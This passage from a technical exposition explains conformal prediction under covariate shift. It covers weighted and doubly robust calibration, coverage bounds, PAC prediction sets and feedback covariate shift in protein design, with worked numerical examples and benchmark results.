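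The method was tested on RxRx1, a collection of microscope images of cells from 51 laboratory experiments, where the task is to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells received. The network was trained on 37 of the experiments. Each of the other 14 served in turn as the test population, with the remaining 13 as calibration data. The methods that needed a likelihood ratio estimated it with logistic regression on the network's features. The table gives the average distance between actual coverage and the nominal 90%, over 50 random splits.

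| Method | Average deviation from 90% |
|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio regularised quantile regression | 1.56 points |
| Doubly robust calibration | 2.62 points |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 4.03 points |
| Protection against a worst-case shift | 5.25 points |
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 5.36 points |

Weighting by the estimated ratio removed only a quarter of the deviation. The measure treats coverage that is too high the same as coverage that is too low, so it doesn't show how often each method missed too many labels. Joshi and colleagues also ran a regression test on 1,994 US communities, predicting violent crime rates from 127 inputs. They created four shifts by calibrating on communities where a given racial group's share was at or below the median and testing on the rest. Ordinary conformal prediction had too little coverage in two cases and too much in the other two, and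 the new method was closer to the target.

*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) applies moment matching to conformal prediction. It chooses bounded weights for the calibration inputs so that weighted averages of many functions of the input match the averages over the test inputs. The test input gets no weight, so the threshold is always finite. The learned threshold q(x) is also always finite. Neither method returns an infinite set to warn the user when a test input is far from all the calibration data, and neither has an exact finite-sample guarantee.

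### Doubly robust calibration

There are two ways to estimate the share of test errors below a threshold t. One is to weight the calibration errors by the estimated ratio. The other is to train a model m(t, x) to predict the probability that the error at input x is below t, and to average its output over the unlabelled test inputs. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* combines them:

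(average of m(t, x) over test inputs) + (weighted average, over calibration examples, of the indicator that the error is at most t minus m(t, x)).

The second part uses the calibration data to correct m's errors. The threshold is the smallest t at which the total reaches 1 − α.

Suppose 98% of infants' errors and 90% of adults' errors in the hospital are below t. The real mix is 5% infants and 95% adults, so 90.4% of all errors are below t. The classifier's weights correspond to a mix of 20% infants and 80% adults. The model m gives the correct 98% for infants, but 86% instead of 90% for adults.

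| Method | Estimated share below t | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 91.6% | +1.2 points |
| Model m only | 86.6% | −3.8 points |
| Both combined | 89.8% | −0.6 points |

The remaining error is the 15-point error in the mix times the 4-point error in the model. If either had been correct, the combined estimate would have been exact. In general, the loss of coverage is at most a constant times the product of the errors in the ratio and in m, plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. In the synthetic test with four inputs, the method had 90% coverage with finite sets, while weighted conformal prediction returned mostly infinite ones.

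For inputs far from the calibration data, the estimates of the likelihood ratio and m are both likely to be poor. The ratio is hardest to estimate where calibration inputs are scarce, and m has to extrapolate there from errors measured elsewhere. When both estimation errors are large, their product is not small, but the method still returns a finite set.

Lei and Candès choose a score that can make coverage less sensitive to errors in the estimated likelihood ratio. If a network's lower and upper limits already contain the label 90% of the time at every input, they need almost no adjustment under any distribution of inputs, so errors in the weights do little harm. Coverage is therefore approximately correct if either the limits or the ratio is accurate. The method still gives the test input its own share of the total weight, so an input far from the calibration data can get an infinite set.

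### Why some knowledge of the shift is necessary

No estimation method can fully recover the finite-sample guarantee. *Doubly Robust Calibration* proves this for inputs and labels with continuous distributions. If a method has coverage of at least 1 − α for every possible covariate shift and every distribution of the label given the input, its sets must include almost every possible label with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over inputs. For example, if a network predicts protein brightnesses around 3.2, its 90% sets would still have to include a value such as a million at least 90% of the time. If labels can be any real number, the average length of the sets is infinite.

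Under covariate shift, the label is independent of whether an example came from the calibration or test data, given the input. The proof uses the confidence set to test this hypothesis, counting a test label outside its set as evidence against it. But Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that, for continuous data, no valid test of such a hypothesis can detect any violation more often than its permitted false-alarm rate, α. The set can therefore exclude a label with probability at most α.

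A continuous input can contain a pattern too fine for any finite sample to reveal. For example, some distant decimal place of a measurement might determine both the label and which of the two distributions the example came from. A user who knows the likelihood ratio w has ruled out such hidden differences between the distributions, but a user who estimates w has to assume they don't exist, usually by assuming that w is smooth or belongs to a known class of functions.

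### Covering a whole class of shifts

*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents another method, which needs no unlabelled test inputs. The user chooses d functions of the input, and the method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α for every shift whose likelihood ratio is a linear combination of those functions.

With two functions, one that equals 1 for infants and one that equals 1 for adults, the class contains every mix of the two groups. The hospital gets 90% coverage for infants and for adults separately, so it doesn't need to know the mix among its later patients. The groups may overlap. With a single constant function, the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

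The method fits the threshold as a linear combination of the chosen functions by minimizing the pinball loss. For each candidate label, it adds the test example with that label to the calibration data, refits the threshold, and keeps the label if its error is no larger than the fitted threshold at the test input. A faster algorithm avoids refitting for every label. As in the argument for Joshi and colleagues' method, minimizing the loss makes the miss rate at most α under every weighting in the class. The fit treats the test example the same way as the calibration examples, so by exchangeability this guarantee also holds for the test example, at any sample size.

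A larger class makes the sets more conservative. With continuous scores, coverage within a group that makes up a share s of the population can exceed 1 − α by up to d/((m + 1)s). For five groups of 20% each and 1,000 calibration examples, this bound is about 2.5 percentage points. If d is at least m + 1, the fitted threshold can pass through every error, and the set is always the whole real line. A user with 1,000 calibration images therefore can't use all 2,048 ResNet50 features as the class.

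For richer classes, Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the threshold smooth. The sets are then usually finite, but coverage under a given shift may fall below 1 − α. The method estimates the actual coverage for each shift, so the user can see where the sets are unreliable.

### A benchmark on engineering data

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven datasets at a nominal 95% level, with five random repetitions. Each dataset had a soft shift, where the calibration and test inputs overlapped, and a hard shift. In five datasets, the hard shift moved all the test inputs beyond the range of the calibration data. In the concrete dataset, this meant predicting the strength of specimens older than 28 days from younger ones.

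Lawal and colleagues estimated the ratio with a penalised logistic regression. At α = 0.05, a set is finite only if the calibration examples' combined weight is at least 19 times that of the test input. The table gives weighted conformal prediction results for these five datasets, with coverage calculated only over the finite sets.

| Dataset | Effective sample size, soft shift | Infinite sets, soft shift | Coverage of finite sets, soft shift | Infinite sets, hard shift | Coverage of finite sets, hard shift |
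|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 38 | 26% | 95% | 97% | 67% |
| Building heating load | 12 | 54% | 94% | 100% | – |
| Power plant output | 172 | 0% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht resistance | 7 | 76% | 90% | 100% | – |
| Ship turbine wear | 130 | 0% | 94% | 100% | – |

Under the hard shift, the true ratio is infinite for every test input in these five datasets, so every set should be the whole real line. The few finite sets occur because a smooth classifier gives finite odds just beyond the edge of the calibration data. On the concrete dataset, only 67% of the finite sets contained the label, but overall coverage was still about 99% because the infinite sets always contain the label. Evaluations of such methods should therefore report the coverage of the finite sets separately. The 11 methods that always return a finite interval had much lower average coverage, between 40% and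 75% over all seven hard shifts.

Lawal and colleagues created the soft shift in six of the datasets, so they knew the true ratio there. Replacing the estimated ratio with the true one raised the share of infinite sets from 26% to 28% and barely changed the coverage of the finite sets. The infinite sets therefore came mainly from small effective sample sizes, and a better classifier would not have removed them. However, these datasets had only 4 to 14 inputs, and a simple classifier was enough to estimate the ratio. On the cell images, which had thousands of features, error in the estimated ratio was a much larger part of the problem.

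## How far one calibration sample can be off

Even when the user knows the likelihood ratio exactly, the coverage guarantee holds only on average over calibration samples. Calibration-conditional coverage is the probability, given the user's one calibration sample, that the set contains the label of a new test input. The user doesn't know this probability.

Without a shift, if the errors are continuous, coverage varies between calibration samples according to a Beta distribution with parameters k and m + 1 − k, where m is the number of calibration errors and the threshold is the k-th smallest of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues and *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) both show this. To derive it, let F(t) be the probability that a test error is at most t, so that a threshold q gives coverage F(q). Applying F to the m calibration errors gives m independent numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. The coverage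 is the k-th smallest of these numbers, so it has this Beta distribution whatever the network.

For the engineer with 19 calibration errors and α = 0.1, k is 18 and coverage averages 90% across calibration samples. But any one sample has a 42% chance of giving coverage below 90%, and an 8% chance of giving coverage below 80%. With 1,000 calibration errors, the standard deviation of coverage is 0.9 percentage points, and nine samples in ten give coverage between 88.4% and 91.5%.

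### How a shift widens the spread

In the airfoil experiment, coverage varied more from split to split with weights than without a shift. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, found the same on four other public datasets (wine, abalone, concrete and a power plant). Large deviations from their 80% target were also more common with weights.

The size of the effect depends mainly on

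K² = E_cal[ w(X)² ],

the average squared likelihood ratio over the calibration distribution. Since w averages 1, K² equals 1 plus the average of (w(X) − 1)², which statisticians call the chi-square divergence between the two input distributions. Without a shift, K² is 1. In the hospital with ratios of 0.1 and 1.9, it is 1.81. Dividing m by K² gives the population version of the effective sample size.

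In *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi proves that for large m, calibration-conditional coverage is approximately normal, with variance

( α²K² + (1 − 2α) × E_test[ w(X) × 1{miss} ] ) / m,

where 1{miss} equals 1 if the set misses the label and 0 otherwise.

The formula comes from considering the threshold that would give exactly the right coverage. At that threshold, a calibration example with ratio w contributes αw to the deviation of the weighted total if its error is below the threshold, and −(1 − α)w if its error is above. These contributions average zero. Their squares contain w², and one factor of w turns the calibration average into a test average. The mean square is therefore α² times the test average of w with missed cases counted as zero, plus (1 − α)² times the test average of w with covered cases counted as zero. Rearranging the terms gives the formula.

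If the likelihood ratio and the misses are uncorrelated in the test population, the last average equals αK², and the variance simplifies to

K²α(1 − α)/m.

With m = 1,000, α = 0.1 and K² = 5, the standard deviation is 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.9 without a shift.

The correlation between the shift and the errors can substantially affect how much coverage varies. Pournaderi simulated three shifts with the same K² of about 2.3, each with 2,000 calibration examples and a 90% target. The standard deviation of coverage was 1.1 percentage points when the shift favoured inputs with large errors, 1.0 when it was unrelated to the errors, and 0.75 when it favoured inputs with small errors.

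### Why another threshold rule would not help much

Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that part of this cost is unavoidable. Take any two input distributions with a bounded likelihood ratio, a large enough m, and any rule that uses the calibration data to choose one threshold for all inputs. For some distribution of errors, the coverage differs from 1 − α by at least

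√( K²α(1 − α)/m ) / (4√2)

with probability at least 1/4. In the example with K² = 5, this is about 0.4 percentage points.

The proof constructs two data distributions that differ slightly in how large the errors are, with the difference at each input proportional to w(x). A sample of m examples can't reliably distinguish them, and no threshold is right for both. The resulting bound has a much smaller constant than the variance formula but depends on K² and m in the same way. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) proves the same rate and shows that weighted conformal prediction attains it. In a construction where test inputs take g different values, each with its own threshold, the error grows by a further factor of √g.

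### When K² is infinite

When K² is finite, the spread of coverage shrinks like 1/√m, even if the likelihood ratio is unbounded. In the normal example, the ratio is unbounded but K² = exp(δ²). Pournaderi proves that the 1/√m rate does not hold whenever K² is infinite. Coverage still approaches 1 − α as m grows, but more slowly.

Suppose the probability that a calibration input has a ratio above t falls like 1/t^p, with p between 1 and 2. The largest of m ratios is then of order m^(1/p), and the total is about m, so a single example has a share of about m^(1/p)/m. This share shrinks more slowly than 1/√m. One example can therefore move the threshold by more than all the ordinary sampling variation, and the error in coverage shrinks only like

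1/m^(1 − 1/p),

apart from factors that grow or shrink more slowly than any power of m.

In one of Pournaderi's simulations, calibration inputs were uniform between 0 and 1 and w(x) was x^(−2/3)/3, which gives p = 1.5. Halving the error then takes about eight times as much data instead of four. As m rose from 250 to 16,000, the spread of coverage shrank like m^(−0.36), close to the predicted m^(−0.33). The inputs with extreme ratios were the easiest to predict, so 99% of their errors fell inside the set. When such an input appeared in the calibration sample, it pulled the threshold down, so most of the rare large deviations were towards too little coverage.

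Wang and Goel's example, w(x) = 1/(2√x), is exactly on the boundary, at p = 2. Its error shrinks like √(log m / m), only slightly more slowly than the usual 1/√m.

### Planning the size of the calibration sample

Turning the simple variance formula around gives the number of calibration examples needed for a standard deviation of s:

m = K²α(1 − α)/s².

At α = 0.1 and s = 0.01, this is 900 × K². The table applies it to the normal example.

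| Shift δ | K² | Standard deviation with m = 1,000 | Examples needed for a standard deviation of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 points | 900 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.6 points | about 2,400 |
| 2 | 55 | 7.0 points | about 49,000 |
| 3 | 8,103 | formula not usable | about 7.3 million |

At δ = 3 and m = 1,000, the formula gives a standard deviation of 85 percentage points, which is impossible for coverage that is mostly near 90% or above. The effective sample size is far below 1, so the normal approximation fails, and about half of the sets are infinite.

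K² equals the average of w over the test distribution. If w has the right scale, the user can therefore estimate K² before measuring any labels, by averaging w over unlabelled test inputs. Averaging w² over calibration inputs also estimates K², but much less reliably. At δ = 2, half of K² comes from inputs above 4. About 1 in 44 test inputs is that large, but only 1 in 30,000 calibration inputs is. A sample of 1,000 calibration inputs would usually contain none, and the estimate of K² would then be far too low.

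### A guarantee for most calibration samples

Even when average coverage is right, about half of all large calibration samples give coverage below 1 − α. A user who will calibrate only once may prefer a guarantee of the form

P( calibration-conditional coverage ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − ρ,

where ρ is the share of calibration samples allowed to fail. A set with this property is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Probably" refers to the calibration sample and "approximately correct" to the permitted share of misses, α.

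Without a shift, the Beta distribution can be used to choose a threshold that gives at least 90% coverage in 95% of calibration samples. With 1,000 calibration errors, this threshold is the 916th smallest error, whereas the ordinary threshold for α = 0.1 is the 901st. This guarantee also requires a larger sample than a guarantee of 90% coverage on average, which needs only nine errors. Even if the threshold is the largest of n errors, coverage is below 90% with probability 0.9^n, which is at most 5% only when n is at least 29.

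This works because split conformal prediction fixes one threshold in advance. Full conformal prediction, which retrains the model for every candidate label, can't give such guarantees without further assumptions, as *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out.

Under a shift, the user can raise the weighted method's nominal level to 1 − α + γ, with γ large enough to allow for sampling variation. For large samples, the normal approximation gives a γ of 1.645 standard deviations at ρ = 0.05. In the example with K² = 5, γ is 3.5 percentage points, so the user sets the level to 93.5% to be fairly sure of at least 90% coverage.

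γ can be too small because the user has to estimate the standard deviation from the calibration data. In Pournaderi's simulations of a normal shift with δ = 1, m = 2,000 and ρ = 10%, about 13% of samples failed. When the examples with the largest weights happen to have small errors, the threshold and the estimated standard deviation are both too low, so γ tends to be smaller in the samples where it most needs to be larger.

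A user who reports sets at several coverage levels needs an even larger γ. In another simulation, Pournaderi computed sets at 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, allowing each a 10% chance of too little coverage. At least one of the four had too little coverage in 22% of samples. A bootstrap that treats all four levels together reduced this to 11%.

**Bounds that hold at any sample size.** Pournaderi and Xiang proved the first such bounds for covariate shift. If w never exceeds w_max, their result is that, with probability at least 1 − ρ, the miss rate is at most

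α + w_max √( 2 log(4/ρ)/m ) + 2C √( w_max/m ).

Nobody has given a value for the constant C, so a user can't compute γ from this bound. The 2026 paper on sharp coverage removes the constant with a simpler argument.

1. Let q₀ be the threshold with coverage of exactly 1 − α. If a set built at the raised level has coverage below 1 − α, its threshold must be below q₀.
2. The calibration errors below q₀ then have at least a share 1 − α + γ of the calibration weight, although they should have about 1 − α.
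3. Multiplying by the total weight turns this into a statement about a sum of m independent, bounded terms. Each has an average of −γ or less, yet the sum is zero or more.
4. Bernstein's inequality, a standard result on such sums, limits the probability of this.

The earlier proof had to control the errors at every possible threshold at once, which introduced C, but the new proof has to control them only at q₀.

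Suppose w_max is 4 and both α and ρ are 5%. The nominal level must then be raised by less than 5 percentage points, because at 100% every set is infinite. Keeping the raise that small would take more than 56,000 calibration examples under the earlier bound, even if C were zero, but takes only about 1,100 under the new argument.

A sharper version of the bound depends much less on w_max. Let T be α times the average likelihood ratio among the share α of test inputs with the highest ratios. For α up to 1/2 and γ below α, the probability that coverage falls below 1 − α is at most

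exp( −mγ² / [ 2α²K² + 2(1 − 2α + 2γ)T + ⅔(αw_max + γ)γ ] ).

Pournaderi illustrates this with a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration population but about 1% of the test population, so the ratio is 21 in the subgroup and 0.99 elsewhere. K² is only 1.2, and the average ratio among the top 5% of test inputs is 5.2. With 5,000 calibration examples and α = ρ = 5%, the bound gives a γ of 1.7 percentage points, which raises the nominal level from 95% to 96.7%. A bound that used only w_max = 21 would raise it by more than 5 points, to above 100%, so all the sets would be infinite.

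These bounds are still cautious because they allow for all the misses falling on the inputs with the highest ratios. In Pournaderi's simulations of rare subgroups and a normal shift, the smallest raise that would have worked was a quarter to a half of the calculated one.

The user also has to know K² and T, or estimate them from unlabelled calibration inputs and allow for the estimation error. In the subgroup example, 10,000 unlabelled inputs are too few, because Pournaderi uses half of them to choose settings and the other half contains only 2.5 members of the subgroup on average. With 5,000 labelled examples, the resulting sets were 29% longer than the unraised ones, compared with 10% when K² and T were known. With a million unlabelled inputs, they were 12% longer.

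In *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2021) use rejection sampling instead of weighting the calibration examples. They keep each example with probability w(X_i)/w_max. The kept inputs have a density proportional to f_cal(x)w(x), which equals f_test(x), so the kept examples are an ordinary sample from the test population. The user can then choose the threshold as if there were no shift.

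In the hospital, w_max is 1.9. The method keeps all 50 adult scans and each of the 50 infant scans with probability 1/19, about 53 on average. With 53 errors, α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the threshold is the second largest error.

Park and colleagues tested the approach on nine shifts built from two large image collections, DomainNet and ImageNet. It met the PAC requirement on all nine, but several existing methods did not. They also extended it to cases where each likelihood ratio is known only to lie within an interval, by guarding against the worst combination of ratios within those intervals.

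Rejection sampling keeps m/w_max examples on average, so it wastes data when the highest ratios are rare. In Pournaderi's subgroup example, it keeps about 5% of the calibration set. With 5,000 examples, its sets were 18% longer than weighted sets without a raised level, while those from a refined version of the raised-level method were 10% longer. Under a milder shift, with ratios up to 4 and 2,000 examples, rejection sampling added less length, 10% compared with 13%. Rejection sampling also allows misses to be counted with exact binomial probabilities, which give tighter bounds than Bernstein's inequality.

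Rejection sampling also makes the result depend on chance. When Pournaderi repeated it 300 times on one fixed calibration set from the subgroup example, coverage ranged from 93.3% to 98.8%, for a target of 95%. As with staircase sets, the user should fix the random seed beforehand.

Clipping the ratios, as in the previous section, can help both methods. In the subgroup example, clipping at 1 reduces the largest ratio from 21 to about 1. It also lowers coverage by at most one percentage point, so the user aims for 96% instead of 95%. With only 2,000 calibration examples, clipping cut the excess length under rejection sampling from 37% to 12%.

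### Why estimated weights can reduce the spread

Pournaderi shows that weights from an estimated likelihood ratio can give a smaller spread of coverage than the true weights, though wrong weights can also bias coverage.

Half of the hospital's calibration population are infants, but suppose that its 100 scans happen to come from 45 infants and 55 adults. The true ratios of 0.1 and 1.9 give the infants a total weight of 4.5 and the adults 104.5, so infants have 4.1% of the weight instead of the correct 5%. If the hospital instead estimates the ratios from the sample, it gets 0.05/0.45 = 0.11 for infants and 0.95/0.55 = 1.73 for adults. The total weights are then 5 and 95, so infants have the correct 5%. The estimated ratios are wrong for the population, but they correct for the chance imbalance in this sample.

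The correction works only if the estimate uses the calibration inputs themselves and the user has plenty of unlabelled test inputs. Pournaderi tested this on a shift of δ = 1 between normal distributions, with 2,000 calibration examples and an 80% target, estimating the shift as the difference between two sample means. When the estimate used the calibration inputs and 8,000 test inputs, the variance of coverage was about 3% lower than with the true ratio. When it used a separate sample of 2,000 inputs from each distribution, the variance was 7% higher than with the true ratio.

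A user who knows the true ratio can get a larger gain. The ratio should average 1 over the calibration inputs, and if it doesn't, the sample has too many or too few high-ratio inputs. Correcting the weighted total for this difference reduced the variance by about 20% in the same example. However, the corrected threshold loses the finite-sample guarantee of average coverage.

The theory for estimated weights assumes a simple, correctly specified model of the ratio, with few parameters relative to the sample size. It does not support training a flexible classifier on the calibration inputs.

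Estimated weights also change how the user should calculate γ. The usual bootstrap resamples the calibration errors but keeps the weights fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty in the weights. In one simulation with 2,000 calibration inputs, 500 test inputs and ρ = 10%, this method failed in 17% of samples. Re-estimating the weights in every bootstrap sample reduced the failure rate to 10%.

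## When the model chooses its own test inputs

The weighted method assumes that the calibration data do not influence which test inputs are chosen. But an engineer with only 96 measured proteins will be reluctant to hold any out of training. If the engineer trains the model on all 96 and the model then picks the new designs, each design depends on the same measurements the engineer wants to use for calibration.

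Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift and define it in three steps.

1. The user has n labelled examples, drawn independently from one distribution.
2. These examples determine a new distribution of inputs, for instance through a model trained on them.
3. The test input comes from the new distribution. The relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

The rule in step 2 can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as reordering the examples doesn't change the result. Active learning, in which a model picks which examples people label next, also fits the definition. Ordinary covariate shift is the special case in which the new distribution doesn't depend on the n examples.

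In their experiments on fluorescent proteins, Fannjiang and colleagues sampled each design x with a probability proportional to

exp(λμ(x)),

where μ(x) is the predicted brightness and λ controls how strongly the sampling favours bright predictions. At λ = 0, every sequence is equally likely. At λ = 6, a protein with a predicted brightness of 1.5 is about 1,300 times as likely as one with a prediction of 0.3.

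### Why the ordinary weights lose their guarantee

The proof for weighted conformal prediction relies on the test distribution being the same whichever example in the bag is the test example.

Feedback breaks this step. If protein j had been the test example, the model would have trained on all the other proteins in the bag, including the one that was actually the design. That would have been a different model, with a different distribution of designs. The correct ratio for protein j is therefore

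v(x_j; D_j) = (density of x_j among the designs that D_j would produce) / f_cal(x_j),

where D_j contains every example in the bag except j, and f_cal is the density of the original inputs. The rest of the proof goes through as before, and the probability that example j is the test example is v(x_j; D_j) divided by the sum of these ratios over the bag. The ordinary weights use the one design distribution that the actual training data produced, so in general they give the wrong probabilities.

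### Holding calibration data out

The simplest remedy is to split the data. The engineer trains the model on one part, uses it to design new proteins, and keeps the rest of the data out of both steps. Once trained, the model is a fixed function, so the distribution of its designs is also fixed and doesn't depend on the held-out proteins. The problem is then ordinary covariate shift, and the method of Tibshirani and colleagues applies with its full guarantee.

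If the calibration proteins are a uniform sample from a library and the designs follow the rule above, w(x) is proportional to exp(λμ(x)). Suppose 100 calibration proteins all have a predicted brightness of 0.3, and a design has a predicted brightness of 1.5. At λ = 2, the design has 11 times the weight of each calibration protein. Its test share is 11/111, or 9.9%, which is just below α = 0.1, so its confidence set is finite. At λ = 4, the design has about 122 times the weight and a test share of 55%, so its set is the whole real line.

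Some design procedures make repeated small changes to a starting sequence and have no explicit formula for the probability of producing a given design. The engineer can still estimate the distribution of designs by running the procedure as many times as necessary.

The engineer can easily lose this independence by computing confidence sets for several values of λ and then making designs with the λ whose sets look best. The calibration labels have then influenced the designs, so the guarantee no longer covers the sets at the chosen λ. Using fresh calibration data for the final sets would restore the guarantee.

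Splitting also leaves fewer examples for training. This matters a great deal with only 96 labelled sequences, but it hardly mattered for the virus-shell proteins, for which Fannjiang and colleagues had more than eight million.

### Full conformal prediction under feedback

Full conformal prediction uses every labelled example for both training and calibration. For a test input x, the user does the following for each candidate label y in a grid.

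1. For each of the n examples, train a model on the other n − 1 examples plus (x, y). The score of the left-out example is its absolute error under this model.
2. Work out the design distribution that this model would have produced. The weight of the left-out example is its density under that distribution divided by its original density.
3. Compute the candidate's score with the model trained on the n real examples, and its weight with the design distribution of that model.
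4. Divide all n + 1 weights by their total. Starting from the smallest score, add up these shares until they reach 1 − α, and keep y if its score is no larger than the score at which this happens.

When y is the true label, these shares are the probabilities from the proof, so coverage is at least 1 − α for any model and any n. Absolute continuity must now hold for every data set that could have arisen, so none of them may lead to designs that the original source could never produce.

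A small example shows how the weights depend on the candidate label. Suppose proteins come from two families, A and B, equally common in the original data. The model predicts each family's average brightness, and the engineer has a 0.9 probability of taking the design from the family with the higher average. A protein in the favoured family has a ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and one in the other family has a ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The data are two A proteins with brightness 4 and 5 and two B proteins with brightness 3 and 4. The averages are 4.5 and 3.5, and the design comes from A. The table shows how to test whether the design's brightness could be as low as 1.

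| Example left out | Average of A | Average of B | Error | Ratio with feedback | Ordinary ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, brightness 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| A, brightness 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| B, brightness 3 | 3.33 | 4 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| B, brightness 4 | 3.33 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Candidate: A, brightness 1 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

If such a dim A protein had been in the training data, the engineer would have favoured family B in three of the four cases. The two real A proteins would have been unlikely designs, so their ratios are low. The candidate's share is 1.8/4.2, or 43%, with feedback and 1.8/5.8, or 31%, with the ordinary ratios. Its error is the largest of the five, so it stays in the set only if its share exceeds α. At α = 0.4, the correct weights keep a brightness of 1 and the ordinary weights exclude it. For a candidate brightness of 8,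 the engineer would favour family A in every row, and the two sets of weights agree.

### The cost, and a shortcut for two kinds of model

The method needs n + 1 models for every candidate label. With 384 proteins and a grid of 111 labels, that is about 43,000 models for a single design.

Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, avoids most of this work. Its coefficients are

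(XᵀX + γI)⁻¹XᵀY,

where X is the table of inputs, Y the list of labels, I the identity matrix and γ the strength of the penalty. The labels enter only through Y, so each prediction is a linear function of every label. When the model trains without protein i but with the candidate (x, y), its prediction for protein i has the form a_i + b_i y. The user fits n + 1 models once, stores the a_i and b_i, and gets the predictions for every candidate label by simple arithmetic.

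The same shortcut works for Gaussian-process regression, a Bayesian method that gives each prediction a mean and a variance. The mean is linear in the labels and the variance doesn't depend on them, so the design rule may use both.

To compute the weights, the user also has to divide exp(λμ(x)) by its sum over all possible sequences, which turns it into a probability. This sum cancels in the split method, but here each model has its own. The sums are manageable for a library of a few thousand sequences, and the user can estimate them from random samples for larger libraries. There is no comparable shortcut for training the neural networks.

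### The fluorescent-protein experiment

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the full method on data in which every possible design already had a measured label. Poelwijk and colleagues had made all 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations of two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions, and measured the red and blue brightness of each.

Each trial started with a random training set of 96, 192 or 384 proteins. A ridge regression was fitted to predict brightness from the 13 positions and their 78 pairs, and the sampling rule then produced one design, with λ set to 0, 2, 4 or 6. Fannjiang and colleagues added simulated measurement noise to the labels and ran 2,000 trials for each setting, with a target coverage of 90%.

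For blue brightness, coverage stayed close to the target. The highest coverage was 92.4%, with 96 training proteins and λ = 6. A coverage estimate from 2,000 trials has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the sets in that setting were slightly longer than necessary.

Most designs had a brightness below 0.5 at λ = 0, but at λ = 4 and above, many reached about 1.5, near the top of the range in the data. The confidence sets grew longer as λ rose and shrank with more training data. With 96 training proteins at λ = 4, and with 96 or 192 at λ = 6, many sets contained the entire range of measured brightness, from about 0.1 to 1.6. None could be infinite, because the grid of candidate labels stopped at 2.2, but sets this long were no more informative than infinite ones.

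The results for red brightness were less favourable. Fannjiang and colleagues counted how often the lower end of the set was above the measured brightness of one of the parent proteins. For blue, this became more frequent as λ rose to 6. For red, it became less frequent as λ rose beyond 2. The average predicted brightness for red kept rising, so an engineer who looked only at the predictions would have had no reason to stop at 2.

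Fannjiang and colleagues also ran full conformal prediction with the ordinary weights, as if the design distribution had been fixed in advance. The sets were often longer than those with the correct weights, and coverage was further above 90%. The excess generally grew with less training data, a higher λ, more complex features or a weaker penalty, all of which make the design distribution more sensitive to any single example. When that sensitivity is low, using the ordinary weights is a reasonable approximation that takes less computation. But no theorem guarantees that this approximation maintains coverage, and in the two-family example it excludes a label that the correct weights keep.

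### Training fewer models

Prinster, Saria and Liu (2023), in *JAWS-X*, dispense with the grid of candidate labels. They start from the jackknife+, a method that trains n models, each with one example left out. Let μ_j be the model without example j, and R_j its absolute error on that example. The interval for x runs from a low quantile of the values μ_j(x) − R_j to a high quantile of the values μ_j(x) + R_j. To account for feedback, example j gets a weight proportional to

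v(x; D without j) × v(X_j; D without j),

where D is the full set of n examples. The test input gets a weight of v(x; D)², placed at minus infinity for the lower end and plus infinity for the upper end.

The same n models can be used for any number of designs, but coverage is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − 2α. The table compares the methods for 192 labelled proteins, 200 designs and a grid of 111 candidate labels.

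| Method | Models to train | Guaranteed coverage at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted split conformal | 1 | 90% |
| Full conformal with feedback weights | about 4.3 million | 90% |
| Weighted jackknife+ | 192 | 80% |
| Weighted jackknife+ with only K of the models | K | 80% |
| Weighted cross-validation with K folds | K | less than 80% |

A user who wants the jackknife+ to guarantee 90% coverage has to set α to 0.05. The interval is then infinite once the test input's share of the total weight reaches 5%, instead of 10%.

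In practice, coverage was higher than the guarantee. With neural networks and random forests on the fluorescent proteins, and λ between 0 and 3, both the weighted jackknife+ and the weighted split method kept coverage at about 90% for α = 0.1, while their unweighted versions did not. The jackknife+ intervals were generally shorter than the split ones, and its designs had higher predicted brightness, because the model could train on all 192 proteins. Weighted cross-validation has the weakest guarantee, but it kept coverage above 90% with as few as four models, and its intervals were about as long as those of the full jackknife+. Prinster and colleagues recommend it for practical use. Using only K of the leave-one-out models preserved the 80% guarantee but made the intervals much longer when K was small.

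### Several rounds of design

A laboratory usually runs more than one round: it measures the new designs, adds them to the data, retrains the model and designs again. By the third round, the data include proteins that two earlier models selected, so the examples are neither independent nor from one distribution.

In Bayesian optimisation, a Bayesian model predicts the outcome of each possible experiment, and a selection rule picks the next one by weighing high predictions against uncertain ones. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (Stanton, Maddox and Wilson, 2023) builds conformal sets into the selection rule, which steers the search towards inputs where the sets are informative. The method estimates the likelihood ratio with a classifier. Because the ratio and the selection rule depend on each other, the method starts with a ratio of 1 everywhere and updates the two in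 turn.

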